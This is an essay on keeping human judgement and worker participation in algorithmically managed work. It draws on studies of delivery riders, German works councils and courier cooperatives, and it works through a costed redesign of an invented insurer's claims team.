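An organisation learns little from overrides unless somebody collects and studies them. An insurer, for example, should record whether a claims handler overrode the software because the handler thinks it is using a wrong fact or because the handler thinks its aim is wrong. The vendor can deal with factual errors, but only the insurer can answer an objection to the aim.

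Even a careful study of these records can underestimate how much the score influences handlers. Suppose the insurer hides the score on a random half of claims and compares decisions with and without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models people who agree with an algorithm more often the longer they have used it, and analyses how this biases studies that randomise case by case. For example, a handler's decisions might match the software's proposals on 60% of claims before she first uses it. A year later, they might match on 80% of claims where the score is hidden and 85% where she can see it. The insurer would estimate the software's influence at 5 percentage points, although it was really 25. Comparing her with similar handlers who had never used the score would give a better estimate.

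### Managers and colleagues

A handler can override a decision about a customer but not her own ranking, so she needs a manager with the power to correct it. Li and Bitterly, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied what such managers do for food delivery riders. They interviewed 20 riders in Shenzhen and surveyed 400 more in Shenzhen and Linyi. An algorithm alone managed half of the surveyed riders and handled their fines, suspensions and dismissals. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, adjusted unfair assignments and helped riders to challenge penalties.

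Riders were more likely to trust management shared by an AI system and a human when they could see the human's role, for instance when a manager publicly intervened over a wrong penalty. It is hard to tell from the survey whether riders valued having a human manager or just getting a fine cancelled. Li and Bitterly therefore also asked 400 American employees to imagine the same job, with the same pay and monitoring, under either an AI system or a human manager. People trusted the AI less even when its decisions were identical to the manager's.

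Trust is a poor measure of control, however. A friendly manager who never changes anything could make riders trust a system they ought to question. Workers also do not always prefer a human in charge. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a retail warehouse where workers who believed an algorithm set their workload were on average 17.9% more productive than those who believed a manager did. The better reason to keep managers is that they can correct the system. Managers do cost money. They may also have favourites, so the team should be able to see which corrections they make.

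Handlers also need chances to compare cases before they can object to a rule together. The evidence for Lazega's claim that monitoring destroys these chances is thin, but protecting them takes little time. If twelve handlers each work 70 hours a fortnight, an hour's meeting each fortnight takes 12 of their 840 hours, or about 1.4%. The insurer would have to keep the manager and any chat-monitoring software out of the meeting and let the handlers choose what to report. They might use the hour to grumble, or agree to be harsh with customers they dislike. The insurer could detect such harshness from their decisions without listening in.

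### A say in the rules

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD with workers from three German manufacturing firms. Changes to a simulated algorithmic management system affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of works councils, which employees elect to represent them, then discussed the system's design. They agreed on a version they thought would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs.

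Social Europe cites this as evidence that participation improves innovation. The result is encouraging, but the participants judged a simulation and had no long-term experience of working under the design they chose. Milanez calls for studies with more people, in more sectors and countries. In OECD surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, training and worker consultation were also associated with better outcomes, but firms that consult their workers may well treat them better in other ways.

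In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a real negotiation, which had a more mixed result. A German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees introduced software that analyses manual work through sensors, some of them worn by workers. Under German law, the works council has to approve technology that could monitor performance. The company tested the software at four sites and then signed an agreement with its works councils. Workers could refuse to take part, the data stayed anonymous, and the company was not allowed to record breaks or monitor individuals, although the software was capable of monitoring them in real time.

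Workers also had some power during the measurements. Engineers needed their knowledge of machine faults and waiting times, and people who distrusted the project could leave the sensors off or deliberately work slowly. Once the company had the data, it no longer needed their help. An engineer described working through about 500 charts to find possible improvements, such as a new layout or packaging machine. Workers took no part in this stage. They felt they were mainly objects of measurement and had called themselves "lab rats". The works council had won protection from surveillance, but the workers had little say in how their work would change.

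The study covers only one company, through 16 interviews and a two-day visit, but it gives some support to the objection that participation may only legitimise decisions already taken. A manager said the company had "strategically integrated" the works council and branch manager into information sessions to show employees that both supported the project. Workers accepted the measurements mostly because they trusted the council and their shift leaders, not because they understood why the company needed the measurements. Social Europe likewise argues that inviting workers to comment shortly before a system is installed gives them no real influence. It calls for collective bargaining over a system's purposes and limits, with independent experts to advise workers' representatives.

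The objection does not apply to every kind of participation. The German works council could have refused its consent, and it restricted what the company could record. An insurer that consults its handlers only after signing the contract, and only about details such as the colour of the buttons, gives them no comparable power. To give them a real say, it would have to consult them while it could still choose another product or none, publish their requests and explain each refusal. Even then, the board could listen to them and still do what it had planned. If that happens repeatedly, the handlers would be better off withdrawing than appearing to endorse the result.

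Couriers who run their own business have much more say. *Chained to the App* (Schreyer, 2024) compares a multinational food delivery company, with roughly 7,000 to 10,000 couriers in Germany, with a German cooperative of 15 members. At the multinational, an app tracks each courier's status and orders. Managers resisted the couriers' attempts to set up works councils, but the couriers eventually succeeded. Their general works council then stopped the company from extending its office staff's personnel software, which analyses employees' feedback, to couriers.

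Six former Deliveroo workers founded the cooperative. Its members make decisions at a plenary every two weeks and know what everyone earns. Their software includes live tracking, but they refuse to use it because customers who watch a courier on a map expect constant movement and cannot see when a problem such as a flat tyre has stopped them. Some members choose to record their rides on Strava, a sports app that ranks performance, but the cooperative does not use the results. Schreyer warns that the app may still encourage them to ride faster and more dangerously.

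The cooperative's software comes from CoopCycle, a network of courier cooperatives. Members cannot see the code, but they can propose changes for all users to discuss, and the developers often fix problems within minutes. If developers answer to the people who use their software, those people can therefore have considerable control over it even when they cannot inspect it.

This control has drawbacks for members. At the time of the study, they earned an hourly rate equal to the minimum wage, bought their own equipment and had no employment contracts. Many did extra work without recording the hours, arguments could become personal, and newcomers felt that longer-standing members had more influence. The cooperative also differs from the multinational in size, ownership and purpose, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of participation. An organisation with 10,000 couriers would need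 representatives instead of the plenary that a team of twelve claims handlers could hold.

The cooperative comes close to an ideal that the social critic Ivan Illich set out in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Illich called a tool convivial if anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. He thought the telephone met this standard because callers decide who to call and what to say.

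An insurer cannot make all its claims software "convivial" in Illich's sense, where people use a tool for purposes they choose themselves. Handlers have to share a queue, and one who chose her own purposes might approve payments to her friends. Illich himself wanted a balance between convivial tools and other kinds. His ideal is most useful for the parts of the software that support a handler's judgement. She should be able to search old files in any order, sort claims by contractor, add a category the designers did not think of, and ignore these features when she does not need them.

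### Knowing enough to question the system

Staff have reason to keep practising without AI, since the Polish doctors found fewer growths when they worked without their software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews other evidence that people can become worse at overseeing AI. Some users treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers may assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These findings show why practice might be necessary, but not how much would be enough.

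The insurer could hide the score on a small random sample of claims and ask handlers to decide without it. This would keep handlers in practice and let the insurer compare their decisions with the software's scores. Some customers would get a worse decision than the software would have proposed, so a colleague should check the score before any refusal goes out.

Organisations can set fixed dates for reviewing a system's goals, because a team that is busy correcting results may never find time for double-loop learning. The support for such reviews comes more from failures like Robodebt than from tests of the reviews themselves, and they can easily become a formality. Questions that could plausibly be answered "no" help, such as whether the insurer would buy the same score again, as does including somebody who can act on that answer.

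The contract should then give the insurer the right to inspect the weightings, test the score on old claims, obtain changes within a set time and leave with its data in a usable form. These rights are of little use without people who can exercise them. The German logistics company at first depended completely on its supplier to operate the sensor software. It took several years to train its own engineers to do the analysis, after which it still licensed the software but no longer needed the supplier's analysts. The knowledge went to engineers at headquarters, however, so workers gained no more control. A smaller firm might have to share an expert with others, and any vendor is likely to charge for the contractual rights.

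An organisation can also require people to explain work they sign. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that authors can use AI tools to solve important open problems without understanding them, and may then be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

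In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute video talk with the author visible. Authors may prepare their slides with AI but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers do not have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper solely because it is poorly presented there. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to be human, take responsibility for the submission and disclose any substantive use of AI.

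The research repository arXiv relies more on punishment. Maruccia (2026) reports that anyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced, and faces a one-year ban for leaving in unchecked AI output. The threat of a ban gives people a reason to check their work, but unlike a talk, it does not show whether they understood it.

Explanations take time to give and to judge. STOC lists 1,665 submissions. If one member of the 99-person programme committee watched a 25-minute video for each, this would take about 694 hours in total, or seven hours per member. A fluent speaker might also rehearse an explanation without understanding it, and a nervous speaker might explain good work badly. The organisers call the new rules experiments and plan to keep those that work. They will not announce paper decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to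 know whether the videos help.

An insurer could try a smaller version, in which a colleague picks one refusal at random each week and asks the handler who signed it to explain it without looking at the screen. The colleague should ask about something in the old files, since the handler could otherwise repeat the software's summary.

### The claims team redesigned

The invented insurer can make several changes within days. It can add "our contractor's repair failed" to the menu of override reasons and stop the clock while handlers read old files. It can make overriding a proposal take no more effort than accepting one, and stop reducing bonuses for overrides. It can also require that a person make any accusation of fraud or decision about an unsafe home, and let the manager correct a handler's ranking if she tells the team why.

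The other changes take staff time. The twelve handlers work 420 hours a week between them, and the insurer estimates the following extra work:

| Change | Extra hours per week |
|---|---|
| Spending 30 minutes instead of nine on 100 claims that involve an earlier repair or a proposed refusal | 35 |
| Deciding 40 claims without the score, at 15 minutes instead of nine | 4 |
| Holding an hour's unmonitored meeting every fortnight | 6 |
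| Reviewing the reasons for ten accepted and ten overridden proposals, at 15 minutes each | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** |

This is about 12% of the team's time, or the work of one and a half handlers. If an hour costs £30, the insurer spends £1,500 more a week. If each wrongly delayed claim costs it £100 in complaints and compensation, the changes pay for themselves when they prevent 15 such delays a week. If they prevent only five, the insurer loses £1,000 a week and has to decide whether treating those customers fairly is worth the money. If it hires nobody, people with simple claims will wait longer so that others have their claims considered properly.

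Accuracy might suffer too, because handlers with more freedom may pay more fraudulent claims. The insurer therefore investigates a random sample of the claims its handlers pay, including some with low scores. If it finds many more frauds among the overrides, it can show the handlers what they missed, or allow overrides in fewer kinds of cases.

Under these arrangements, another customer reports a third leak from the same joint. Her claim again scores 84, and the software recommends an investigation. The handler reads the old files with the clock stopped, pays the claim and chooses the new menu entry. At the next meeting, the handler learns that four colleagues have had similar cases. They collect twenty such cases and ask for the score to exclude any claim that follows a failed repair by the insurer's own contractor.

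The vendor's contract comes up for renewal in June, so the insurer schedules its review for March, while it can still switch vendors. The review includes two handlers elected by their colleagues, the manager, the repairs department, an independent expert and a director with authority over the contract. The expert tests the proposed change on last year's claims and finds that it would have spared 300 honest customers an investigation and let through four frauds. The repairs department disputes some of the cases, but the director accepts the change and makes it a condition of renewal, along with the right to inspect the score and the right to leave the contract.

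The handlers also want to raise the target from nine minutes to fifteen for all simple claims. The director refuses because most of these claims need no extra reading and slower payment would hurt customers. The handlers get this reason in writing, and the target goes back on the agenda in September, when they can bring figures on the files they had no time to read.
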